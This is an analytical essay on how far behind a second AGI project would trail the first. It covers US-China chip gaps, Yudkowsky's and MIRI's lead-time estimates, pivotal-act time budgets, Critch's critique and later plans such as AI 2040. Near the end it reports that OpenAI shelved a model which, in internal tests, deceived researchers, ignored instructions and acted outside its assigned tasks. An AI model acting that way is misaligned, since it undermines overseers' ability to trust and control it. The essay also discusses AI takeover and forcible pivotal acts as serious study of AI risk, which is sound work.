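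The gap between the United States and China is wider in chip production. American export controls keep the best chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese companies, which leaves Huawei as the leading Chinese supplier. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia. Estimates quoted by the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, put Huawei's 2026 output at 1% to 2% of American production.

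Memory is one of Huawei's main constraints. In a longer report, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of the fast memory AI chips need as Huawei does in 2026, and that this advantage will shrink to 11 times by 2028. But Nvidia is also getting more computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China supplied in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

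The largest data centres show a similar gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimated how much power its computers could use by counting the cooling units on and around the buildings, and inferred which chips Huawei could have installed from what it was selling when each building opened. They estimate that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times the computing power of their central estimate for the Huawei site.

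Under the illustrative rates, a project with only Horinger would therefore reach the same level about 18 months after one using all of Colossus 2. The delay could be longer, because Horinger's computing capacity is unlikely to double every year. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, or about 45% a year from August 2026. At that rate the delay would be about 22 months. Even this much smaller site cost an estimated $6.4 billion, so a university or a group of hobbyists could not build one.

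A Chinese project could also use chips from sites other than Horinger. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, the main type at Horinger. On the performance figure that Cottier and Bye use, those chips together equal almost 700,000 H100s, or about three-fifths of Colossus 2. They are spread across many owners and places, so combining them into one project would be difficult. But a Chinese project with most of them would have a far smaller disadvantage than one with only Horinger.

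AI Futures Project likewise argues that the balance between the United States and China depends on how much computing power one project controls, so China could catch up or even take the lead if it concentrated its chips better than the United States did. In the group's scenario, China starts to do this in 2026 while American computing power stays divided among competing companies.

Developers on both sides treat chips as a major source of the American lead. According to the Hudson Institute, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it competes with them, argued in 2026 that looser chip controls could let China come close to the frontier by 2028. Yet Brookings puts the best Chinese models only "several months or more" behind the American ones, while a 25-fold gap would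 imply about 17 months at recent growth rates. Much of the difference is probably because American companies divide their chips so widely, and because published ideas and distillation let Chinese developers do more with theirs.

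## Expert judgement: MIRI's estimates of the window before a second project

MIRI relied on the judgement of its researchers, above all Yudkowsky, because when it was making its plans nobody had the data needed to estimate a follower's delay from its supply of chips. His estimates of how long other projects would take to reach AGI after the first range from almost nothing, if spies copy the code, to three years. Nearly all date from 2021 and 2022. Before then he expected takeoff to be so fast that the length of the lead would hardly matter.

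### When a week was enough

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated takeoff on their shared blog. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", meaning that a single AI would make the gains within weeks or hours while other people's AI stayed roughly where it was. Under those conditions, a project with a lead of either six months or two years would finish takeoff alone, so he had little reason to ask which lead was more likely.

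He expected the gains to stay local because AI programs had so little in common. A programmer could download a database of chess games, but could not buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new program. Even if two copies of the same program each saw an apple for the first time, they would store what they learned in different forms and need a specially designed language to exchange it. An AI's improvements to its own code would be just as hard to pass on.

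Yudkowsky offered a rough calculation to argue that takeoff would be fast. A processor that performs two billion steps a second completes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. Takeoff might need almost any number of steps, so he thought it would be a coincidence if the number fell within that narrow range. Takeoff would therefore probably last less than a week or more than a century. He admitted this was a "pretty naive version" of the argument. It leaves out everything that ties AI progress to a human timescale, such as the months that developers now spend on a training run.

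Two days later Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". The lead does matter in a takeoff that long, because the project has to stay ahead of its rivals, or hidden from them, the whole time. Yudkowsky did not estimate how far behind the rivals would be.

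In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper for MIRI, Yudkowsky described an extremely local takeoff, in which the few leading projects publish little and the first AI's abilities rise sharply towards the end. A competitor "only seven days behind" is then so much weaker that the leading AI can shut it down or restrict its growth. For a seven-day lead to become a thousandfold advantage, capability would have to double about every 17 hours. Yudkowsky chose seven days to show how small a lead could be decisive, not to predict the actual gap.

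The paper also describes the opposite extreme, a global takeoff, in which AI systems are similar enough to trade improvements, developers earn more by selling a discovery than by hiding it, and those who fall behind catch up easily, as China was then doing by importing knowledge from richer countries. In this scenario, by the time anyone can solve 90% of a hard problem, someone else can already solve 88% of it. Yudkowsky still leaned towards a local takeoff, mainly because he expected high returns from self-improvement. But he conceded part of Hanson's case. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared algorithms, and this made the global scenario seem to him "not completely unthinkable".

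Since then, AI has moved towards Hanson's picture in this respect. The leading language models are variations on one basic design, and useful ideas spread between developers. The incompatibility that Yudkowsky expected to protect a frontrunner has largely disappeared.

By September 2021 he had also changed his mind about what the first AGI would be like. In that month's chat, he said he had been surprised by how little complexity a system needed before it started to generalise, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He could now imagine a system reaching somewhat above human level without rewriting itself, and staying there for a while before takeoff began. Its owners would have a useful AGI but not a superintelligence, so the time before another project had a similar AGI would become important.

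### The figures of 2021 and 2022

Yudkowsky said in the chat that the outlook was grim for technical rather than social reasons. He said that even a handful of cooperating projects could do nothing to stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". In his DeepMind example, the second project succeeds a year after DeepMind, and AGI starts to reach Facebook and hobbyists after two years. He doesn't make clear whether those two years start with DeepMind's success or the second project's.

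Further on he explained that a three-month lead might arise if a developer keeps publishing until the last months, when it has become obvious that its system will scale to AGI, and only then stops. Almost everything a rival needs is already public by then, so the rival needs only three more months of work. He used two years for a developer that "successfully prevents proliferation". He did not know how to hold back the next competitor for more than a couple of years, even in a plausible best case. The two figures therefore correspond roughly to stopping publication too late and stopping it in time, although he did not present them that way when he first gave them.

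Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known figure, from *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, is that five more actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the first can. The essay also uses shorter and longer intervals. *AGI Ruin* argues that building only a weak, safe system would not stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later, and that if somebody did stop Facebook, an open-source group might destroy the world after a year. Elsewhere the threat is "the next AGI project up" after two years, or an unnamed actor in "six months or three years".

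### Four different intervals

The table separates figures for the next project of any kind from figures for the next one reckless enough to cause a disaster. Most of the intervals in *AGI Ruin* start when the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, not when it first builds AGI.

| Time until | Yudkowsky, 2013 | Chat, September 2021 | *AGI Ruin*, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next project | 7 days, as a hypothetical | About 1 year | 2 years, in one example |
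| The next careless project | – | 3 months or 2 years; about 2 years in the DeepMind example | 6 months (Facebook); 1 year (an open-source group); 6 months or 3 years (unnamed) |
| The fifth follower | – | – | 2 years |
| A rival that starts from leaked work | – | Almost no time, with stolen code; 3 months, if the leader closes too late | – |

A single sequence of events could produce many of these numbers. If the five followers arrive evenly over 24 months, they come about five months apart. The third follower, which is the fourth group with AGI and the one Yudkowsky feared would not hold back, arrives after 14 months. A thief might have a working copy within days. Someone who quoted "days", "five months", "a year or so" and "two years" from this one scenario would appear to be reporting a wide disagreement.

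The wait for a careless project also depends heavily on what share of projects are careless. If half are, and followers keep arriving about every five months, the average wait is two followers, or about ten months. If only one in five is careless, the average wait is about two years. Persuading a few leading developers to be careful could therefore gain more time than slowing them all slightly.

Some of the difference between the estimates is real, however. In the chat, AGI starts to reach Facebook after two years, but in *AGI Ruin*, published nine months later, Facebook is only six months behind. The second project arrives no later than Facebook, so if Facebook is six months behind, the second project cannot be two years behind. The essay's main claim is that there will be five more dangerous actors in two years, but another passage describes a half-dozen would-be AGI builders threatening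 the world after six months. Yudkowsky may have shortened his estimate and then applied it inconsistently, but more probably he was picking a plausible interval each time he needed an example.

### Would followers really arrive that fast?

Yudkowsky gave three reasons for expecting followers soon: researchers publish their algorithms, GPUs are everywhere, and people steal code.

He blamed publication on the way researchers earn status and pay. In the chat he described steps from a quiet internal result to an announcement, a paper, the code and the trained model. Each step brings the researcher more prestige and shortens the time left before AGI. He wanted DeepMind to promote people for unpublished work, and to let them do it in small groups that kept their ideas secret even from the rest of the company. One participant thought this was less of an obstacle than he suggested, since DeepMind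 and OpenAI were already withholding some work. The large developers have become more secretive since then, mostly for commercial reasons, but their rivals still learn from them through former employees, products and distillation.

*AGI Ruin* argues that weaker and weaker actors, with ever smaller fractions of the world's computing power, will become able to build AGI. Better algorithms have kept pushing in that direction. The essay does not specify how much computing power the five followers would need, but the earlier calculation for chip shortages gives a rough idea. At its illustrative rate of sixfold a year, a follower can make up a 36-fold shortage in two years. For there to be five followers within two years, five projects would therefore need to know the method and have at least one thirty-sixth of the computing power the leader used.

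That seems possible, because several large companies have that much computing power. The home hobbyists mentioned in the chat do not, so they could follow within two years only by running a copy of someone else's system. Six months would also be hard for Facebook, which at the same rates would need about two-fifths of the leader's computing power, along with the leader's methods.

Theft could make all these delays irrelevant. Yudkowsky imagined a company in which 150 people know an idea and every system administrator can reach the code. Some would talk about the idea over a beer, and once the danger became obvious, people of doubtful loyalty would copy the files. If the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services each stole the code, China and Russia might sensibly decide not to run it, but France might pass it to three French companies. How soon a theft happens depends on the frontrunner's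 security, so it can't be predicted from a general estimate of how fast research spreads.

Other participants in the chat questioned whether a follower with AGI would cause a disaster. One argued that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, and that a careful frontrunner could remove rivals' temptation to build their own AGI by supplying the benefits they want from automated intelligence. Yudkowsky thought many developers would go ahead anyway, because they expected AGI to be exciting or profitable and didn't expect it to destroy the world. The participant's argument applies better to governments and companies that have taken the danger seriously than to those that haven't.

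Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who took part under his own name, suggested that governments could eventually make dangerous systems harder to run by requiring AI hardware to check a mathematical proof that a program stays within safe limits before running it. Yudkowsky replied that today's systems are vast arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret, and that nothing provable about their arithmetic would show whether they were trying to harm people. Omohundro hoped that developers would soon replace the methods behind these systems with more precise ones. Even if they did, there would still be millions of older chips that don't check for a proof.

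Yudkowsky was less pessimistic about the first few followers. When MIRI published the chat, he added that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather cooperate than destroy the world. He added this after another researcher, Andrew Critch, reminded him that predicting failure can discourage people from trying. His pessimism was about the period after the technology had spread beyond those companies.

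MIRI may itself have added to the number of competing AGI projects. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, an essay from 2025, criticises MIRI's plan from around 2013 to build a safe, world-changing AI, arguing that it predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, first met the idea of AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced the founders to an investor. A commenter objected that giving talks and making introductions was separate from the plan to build an AI, and doubted that DeepMind's founders had ever expected MIRI to succeed. That objection is reasonable, but warning people about AGI may still have brought in more competitors, whatever MIRI intended to build.

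A few researchers still think the old scenario is more likely than the one behind these figures. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes describes a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes finds this much more plausible than most alignment researchers do. He says their opinions range from "extraordinarily unlikely" to "already falsified". One commenter estimated about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips would make this leap in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. If Byrnes is right, the lead will depend mainly on how long one team's idea stays secret, and much less on how many chips its rivals own.

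### How much the figures are worth

Almost all of these estimates are informed guesses by Yudkowsky, who had thought about AGI for two decades. They roughly indicate that the window is more likely to be months or a few years than decades, but their agreement adds little support because they come mostly from one person. When a participant in the chat summarized his position as the nearest competitor being less than two years behind, Yudkowsky did not dispute the number, but this shows only that the participant had understood him.

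He did not derive the figures or say how confident he was in them. MIRI's researchers were more explicit about when AGI would arrive. Nate Soares, in a passage introducing the published chat, put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85% and listed his reasons. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on the date, and their median answer was nine years away. Those forecasts are much easier to test against events than "3 months or 2 years", which would fit almost any lead time in that range and gives no probability for a longer one.

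Yudkowsky's loose estimates were adequate for his argument. He thought nobody could align a powerful AGI in three months or in two years, so his conclusion was the same for both. Similarly, *AGI Ruin* uses its many intervals to make the point that an act which fails to stop the next developer only postpones the disaster, and changing six months to a year would not affect that point. The estimates are a problem for someone who is more hopeful about alignment and wants to use them for planning. If the safety work would take a year, it matters a great deal whether the window is six months or two years, and Yudkowsky gave no reason for choosing between them.

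In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that no mathematics could predict the course of a fast takeoff, because real progress would include jumps and bottlenecks that feedback would amplify. The lead between AGI projects has similar irregularities, since one theft or one missed idea could change it by a year.

### From a window to a halt

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, before anyone could test the estimates. Its new priority, according to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless actors. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later.

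MIRI wrote that until recently it had seen much more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI. It changed its mind because it had become more pessimistic about finding a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians had reacted more sensibly to warnings than it expected. At a US Senate forum, for instance, the majority leader opened by asking attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI still thought policy work very unlikely to succeed, but it considered every other plan it knew of worse. Not all of its staff agreed with the choice, and one wrote in a footnote that research remained MIRI's greater strength.

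The release of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some MIRI researchers think that a world-destroying AGI might need few or no new algorithms. MIRI gave this as a reason for pessimism about how soon AGI might come. It also affects the lead, because a frontrunner has less to keep secret if AGI needs fewer new ideas.

A halt that applied to everyone would remove the need to estimate the window. *AGI Ruin* had already argued that if only the most powerful actors hold back, weaker ones catch up later, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. MIRI endorsed an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, but a limit on size alone would not work for long. If the limit allowed runs a thousand times too small to produce an AGI, and better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed to a third each year, a permitted run would be large enough after little more than six years.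 Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms as well.

Other writing associated with MIRI gives less weight to the period in which a first AGI stays near human level. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* says that an AGI that can do science and engineering is likely to vastly outperform humans, either immediately or very quickly. *The Problem*, a later statement of MIRI's position, argues that AI is unlikely to stay long at the level of the best human scientists, because developers can sometimes give it ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many GPUs. If the first AGI passes through human level that quickly, its owners will have little time to use it safely, however far behind the second project is.

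It is unclear whether MIRI still stands by the figures from 2021 and 2022. The 2024 update gives no estimate of the time between a first and a second project. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that whoever wins the race will lose control of the result, so its argument does not depend on such an estimate. In December 2025, people discussing *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* described MIRI as still working for an international ban, perhaps followed by a programme to make humans more intelligent. One of them understood Yudkowsky to believe that the best anyone could hope for was an extra decade or two before superintelligence. This is a second-hand estimate of how long a ban might delay the first project, not of how soon a second would follow.

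## The lead that a pivotal act was thought to need

An estimated lead of three months to two years is useful for planning only if we also know how long the frontrunner needs. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* came closest to an answer. He wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like, and MIRI published it in 2022. Its figures fit a simple time budget, though it contains no formula.

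The lead, *L*, runs from the day the frontrunner's system becomes powerful enough to destroy the world to the day the nearest careless rival has a system that can do the same. In that time, the frontrunner has to make its system safe enough to trust with one large task, which takes *S*, and then carry out the task, which takes *A*. The plan works only if *S* + *A* is less than *L*.

Yudkowsky put *S* at a year or more. He expected an unavoidable period in which the project could not yet align its AGI well enough to carry out even the smallest act that would stop everyone else. During that period, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world immediately.

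He gave no figure for *A*, which depends on the act. An AGI that broke into its rivals' computers might finish in days, while one that had to design and manufacture something new could need months. Whatever the act was, it had to stop the other projects completely. Yudkowsky expected the first usable AGI to be far weaker than a superintelligence and unable to defend anyone against one. Its operators would barely be able to run it safely, even with constant supervision, so they could not let other projects continue and intervene only when one became dangerous.

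According to the essay's summary, *L*, the lead over less cautious projects, must be at least a year. Yudkowsky then graded projects on their resources. He rated a project as merely "improving" if it could get things done a year ahead of the general field, provided DeepMind did not try first. An "adequate" project needed a two-year lead over everyone, and rivals should not obviously be able to catch up even if they tried. His top grade went to a single global project that could spend ten or more extra years on alignment, which he labelled unrealistic.

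### Six months, one year and two years

The table applies the budget to three leads, using Yudkowsky's minimum of 12 months for the safety work and an illustrative two months for the act.

| Lead over the nearest careless rival | Time left after the safety work | Time left after the act | Longest safety work that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months short | 8 months short | 4 months |
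| 1 year | None | 2 months short | 10 months |
| 2 years | 12 months | 10 months | 22 months |

With a six-month lead, the safety work is half done when the rival arrives. With a one-year lead, the frontrunner finishes the work just as the rival arrives and has no time left to act, which explains why Yudkowsky did not consider one year adequate. A two-year lead leaves a margin of ten months, but he gave one year as the minimum for the safety work, and the margin disappears if the work takes 22 months.

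The frontrunner also has to guess *L*, because it doesn't know exactly how far along its rivals are. If it believes it has two years but has only one, then ten months into its safety work it will have two months left, not fourteen. It could then act with a system it does not trust, or wait and hope that the rival is more careful than expected.

### Why secrecy was part of the budget

The lead lasts only while rivals have to do the work themselves. Yudkowsky therefore counted closed research and security among his six requirements, alongside resources, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good and a deep understanding of alignment. If the code leaked to the public during the dangerous year, he thought the world would certainly end. If it leaked to several companies or intelligence agencies, he thought disaster was extremely likely, because at least one would misjudge the danger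 and each would fear the others.

Leaked ideas would be slower to use but still very damaging. Yudkowsky guessed that a rival with the key ideas and lessons could build an unaligned, world-destroying AGI with 10% as much labour, and in less time. Suppose the leader's AGI took 1,000 researcher-years. A rival with 200 researchers would need five years to do the same work, but with the leaked ideas it would need only 100 researcher-years, or six months. (This assumes that the rival has enough computing power and can divide the work evenly.)

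The frontrunner in the example above needs 14 months. If its ideas leak on the first day of a two-year lead, the rival arrives after six months and the frontrunner fails. To succeed, it has to keep its ideas secret for at least the first eight months. The leak also creates new competitors. A group of 50 people that would have needed 20 years on its own could now finish in two.

Yudkowsky's security standard was that nobody should be able to steal the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year. An adequate project would keep its AGI in a guarded server room with no outside connection, and would screen its staff much as governments do for security clearances. Even a major government should need more than a routine operation to steal the work unnoticed. His standard for closure required everyone on the project to agree that secrecy was necessary and to learn only what they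 needed to know.

He expected researchers to object that somebody else would publish a similar idea six months later anyway. Even if they were right, six months is a quarter of a two-year lead. The objection is stronger for a project with dozens of ideas to protect, because rivals will find some of them independently no matter how good its security is.

The requirements can also conflict. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for a two-year lead, and that anyone else who wanted one would have to overtake it, merge with it or persuade its co-founder Demis Hassabis to keep more research closed. But he wrote that when a tightly closed project joins a looser one, the combined project is only as closed as the looser one. A merger could therefore lengthen the nominal lead while making the work easier for outsiders to take.

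### Making the safety work shorter

In December 2017, a month after Yudkowsky wrote his essay, MIRI published an account of what success would probably require. MIRI didn't specify a number of months, but wrote that the leading project would need enough of a lead to spend "a substantial amount of time on safety measures". It did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions for success. Most of its advice was about reducing the work a project would have to do during its lead.

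One way was to build what MIRI called a minimal aligned AGI, with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that developers were supposed to over-engineer this system for safety. It corrects some readers who took the term to mean a minimally aligned AGI, on which developers would do as little safety work as they could get away with. Developers were also supposed to limit what the system could do, because every extra capability is one more thing to align and can fail in its own way. A good design would fail safely even if the system turned out much smarter than intended.

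The other way was to choose the right kind of system years in advance. MIRI wanted developers to understand their AGI well enough to explain what problem each part of it was working on, much as the makers of secure software can explain why it has no unforeseen holes. It expected that developers who started with most other approaches could not align their systems afterwards without "long, multi-year delays". If the delay were three years, even Yudkowsky's adequate project would finish a year too late. His minimum of one year is therefore realistic only for a project that chose its design with alignment in mind. Today's developers did not choose their designs that way, and nobody can yet explain a large language model in the way MIRI wanted.

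When MIRI published *Six Dimensions*, one commenter doubted that a limited task would save much work. If the task is to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects, nearly all the difficulty is in specifying which side effects are undesirable. The commenter thought that "what this person wants" might be easier to define mathematically, so an AI that worked out human wishes and followed them could be easier to build. Yudkowsky replied that this would be much harder than building an AI that accepts correction, because developers would have to learn what people want in situations far outside their data, from human judges whom a powerful AI could fool. His reply is convincing about the risk of the more ambitious system, but it doesn't make undesirable side effects any easier to specify.

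### What had changed by 2021

In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky still put the best realistic lead at about two years, but he had become more pessimistic about what a developer could do in that time. In 2017 he had guessed that it "might be possible to save the Earth" if DeepMind adopted closure, good security and the right understanding of alignment under trustworthy leaders. In 2021 he said that aligning an AGI powerful enough to stop the next project was too hard to do in two years, so even a developer that kept its technology from spreading for that long would need what he called a miracle.

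He still wanted secrecy, because even after a breakthrough in alignment the work would take some minimum amount of time, and a project could use the breakthrough only if it had that time. But he no longer valued extra time in itself. When a participant suggested using public fear to slow the field, he asked what a delay of three months or two years would be for if everyone died at the end.

In the budget's notation, *S* had risen from at least a year to more than two years, with no upper limit. A MIRI employee wrote in the comments on *Six Dimensions* that Yudkowsky and Soares thought their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction that seemed promising enough to concentrate on. The employee added that the two thought MIRI's projects were progressing too slowly for the time left before AGI. Because they had spent years on one family of approaches, their judgement is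 good evidence that those approaches were slow, but weaker evidence that all approaches must be.

### Whether the plan shortens the lead

The budget assumes that rivals' research and the frontrunner's secrecy determine *L*. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch argued that planning a pivotal act would itself reduce *L*. He was criticising the idea that the first developer of a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force, for example by wiping their data, destroying their chips with tiny robots or threatening them. Staff who leave such a project will tell others what it intends. Rivals then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks. In the two-year example, a gain of only ten months would use up the entire margin.

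Critch also expected the plan to damage the project from the inside. The project would have to hire people comfortable treating the rest of the world as an adversary, and they would have trouble trusting one another as the team grew. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them or prepare a defence. They might then cut short the safety work that the lead was supposed to give them time to do.

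Critch accepted much of the reasoning behind pivotal acts, including that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects continued, one of them would probably build an unsafe system eventually. But he denied that the first developer had to stop them by itself. He argued that long before AGI, a company will probably have surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. He even thought humanity should develop ways to disable dangerous hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he didn't want AGI developers to plan to use them.

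One commenter answered that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". People who favour a unilateral act usually do so because they don't expect the United Nations or anyone else to step in, so telling them whose job it is doesn't help. Another commenter said that a project with more political ability needs less technical ability, and vice versa. This is a useful way to read the budget, because a developer that can get governments to restrain its rivals needs a less powerful AGI and may have longer to make it safe.

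In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions take many smaller steps. This would take more coordination but might involve less extreme risks. According to a commenter's paraphrase of the discussion under the sequel, Yudkowsky replied that Critch's example still relied on steps well outside what is politically acceptable. But what is acceptable can change. A year later MIRI itself moved towards an international halt, partly because politicians had taken warnings more seriously than it expected, which gives some support to Critch's view.

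### Time pressure after the act

A successful pivotal act could still leave little time. Stopping every other project removes the pressure from rivals, but the people in charge may have a deadline of their own. In one thought experiment, the UN Security Council authorises an AI that permanently shuts down all unauthorised projects and lets a global electorate choose the goals of a more powerful successor, but for internal reasons the electorate has to choose quickly. Nearly all the proposed goals would turn out well, but one has an unnoticed flaw that would lead humanity to die out contentedly over a few dozen generations. If that proposal wins the vote before anyone finds the flaw, the act will only have postponed extinction.

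The scenario assumes that the internal deadline exists, so it shows that such a deadline is possible, but not that it is likely. But it fits a worry Yudkowsky had in 2017. He thought whoever commanded the first AGI would be able to veto anything anyone later did with such systems, and could permanently lose most of the future's potential value. MIRI's plan depended on a long, stable period after the act, but the time budget covers only the period before it.

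Other acts would give researchers more time to work without lengthening anyone's lead. One of Arbital's examples is an AGI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. In a day the copies would have about 27 years to work on alignment, and in a month more than 800. The researchers might still fail, but a rival six months behind would no longer be a serious constraint. The frontrunner would first have to align an AGI well enough to build the scanners, so most of the difficulty would still be in *S*.

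### Whether one act is needed at all

Christiano rejected the premise that any single act has to be pivotal. He thought aligned AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, producing convincing demonstrations of the risk, and taking the economic and military opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow explosively.

The frontrunner then needs only enough of a lead to cover the extra time that careful development takes. If making each generation of AI safe adds two months, a company with a six-month lead can stay in front for three generations. Meanwhile, it can try to make the safety measures faster or get its rivals to adopt them. MIRI's version, by contrast, requires at least a year of safety work before the system does anything to reduce the danger.

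A commenter on Critch's essay similarly argued that a safe leading project could develop vaccines against engineered viruses, deter attacks and help countries reach agreements, and that its advantage might grow as it earned money. But the commenter acknowledged that the time spent on safety might let a less cautious project overtake it. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's own alignment scheme would be "orders-of-magnitude too costly". If a safe system takes ten times as long to build as an unsafe one, no realistic lead is long enough under either approach. Christiano's approach is better if the overhead of safety is small, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether it would be.

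### Plans for different amounts of time

Later planners asked what to do with whatever time was available instead of whether a lead was adequate. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario, *AI 2040*, that recommends what it calls Plan A. In this plan, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the alternatives that the scenario considers.

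| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down | About ten years |
| B | The United States sabotages Chinese projects | As long as the sabotage works |
| C | A responsible company spends its own lead | Part of a lead of 1 to 12 months |
| D | The leading company races | Little or none beyond what racing allows |
| S | Governments shut down AI development | As long as the shutdown lasts |

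Plan C is closest to MIRI's situation in 2017, but with a shorter lead. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes advice from Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, to a company whose competitors will overtake it within 1 to 12 months. They advise it to pause only once its AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. A month of pause is more useful then because the AI can do much of the safety work. They advise the company to use most of its lead during the pause, then let systems it has reason to trust manage AI development. It should save part of the lead for those systems, which will also need time to build their successors safely.

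This could change the earlier calculations. If AI makes safety work five times as fast, Yudkowsky's 12 months shrinks to 2.4, and a company with a six-month lead can do the work and still keep two months in reserve. But if a quarter of the work is human checking that AI can't speed up, the total is 4.8 months, which is too long for the company to keep that reserve. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the bottleneck once the AI is this capable, so they advise against simply building a smarter one to finish the research faster.

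They would pause earlier if the lead were unusually large, or if the company could no longer control its AI. They would also slow down early if its security were bad. If Chinese projects advance mainly by stealing American models and methods, they slow down whenever the American leader does, so a delay barely shrinks the lead. The American company could then slow to the speed China would reach without the thefts. Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2017 was nearly the opposite, because the leak he feared was of a system already able to destroy the world, and a thief would need nothing more. A thief who gets an ordinary research model still needs the leader's next idea.

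Greenblatt and Larsen say an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, because a lead of a few months leaves time for so little safety work. Their list of possible endings also includes something like a pivotal act. After the handover, the leading project might share a cheap alignment method with its competitors, outpace them, get governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. They also consider a company that stops improving its AI, lets rivals overtake it and gives the results of its safety research to whoever wins, but they doubt that any chief executive would agree to this.

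Supporters of Plan A expect the chance of success to rise with each extra year. One advocate said the important question is how the chance of solving alignment changes with the amount of lead time spent, and expected substantial gains from having years or decades instead of no time. This advocate opposed a much longer shutdown, partly because such agreements often collapsed in war games. According to Mowshowitz, Soares called the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted the plan would work. Soares expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers, in which case the fivefold speed-up in the example would mostly produce mistakes faster. He therefore hopes Plan A would produce enough warning signs for governments to switch to a shutdown.

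### Whether a developer will spend its lead

All of these plans except Plan D need somebody to give up progress voluntarily, and two decisions in 2026 offer some evidence about whether companies will. In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A company that pauses unilaterally uses up its lead, or falls behind if it has none. Anthropic could still pause, but rivals and governments can no longer count on it. The decision also weakens any plan that depends on a careful company holding back while others catch up, because Anthropic was one of the developers Yudkowsky had thought might do so.

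In September, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. Citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

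This shows that a leading company will accept a commercial loss when its own tests go badly. But the loss was limited, because OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month, and could continue its research. Yudkowsky's budget would require a company to hold back a far more valuable system for at least a year.

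## Measurements: the gaps between AI developers today

Nobody can yet measure the time between the first AGI and the second, but the gaps between today's developers are much easier to observe than when Bostrom and Yudkowsky made their estimates, because independent testers run the same tasks on every major company's models and the release dates are public. To measure a gap, a researcher chooses a score and counts the months from when the leader's model first reached it to when the follower's did. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, 14 months later.

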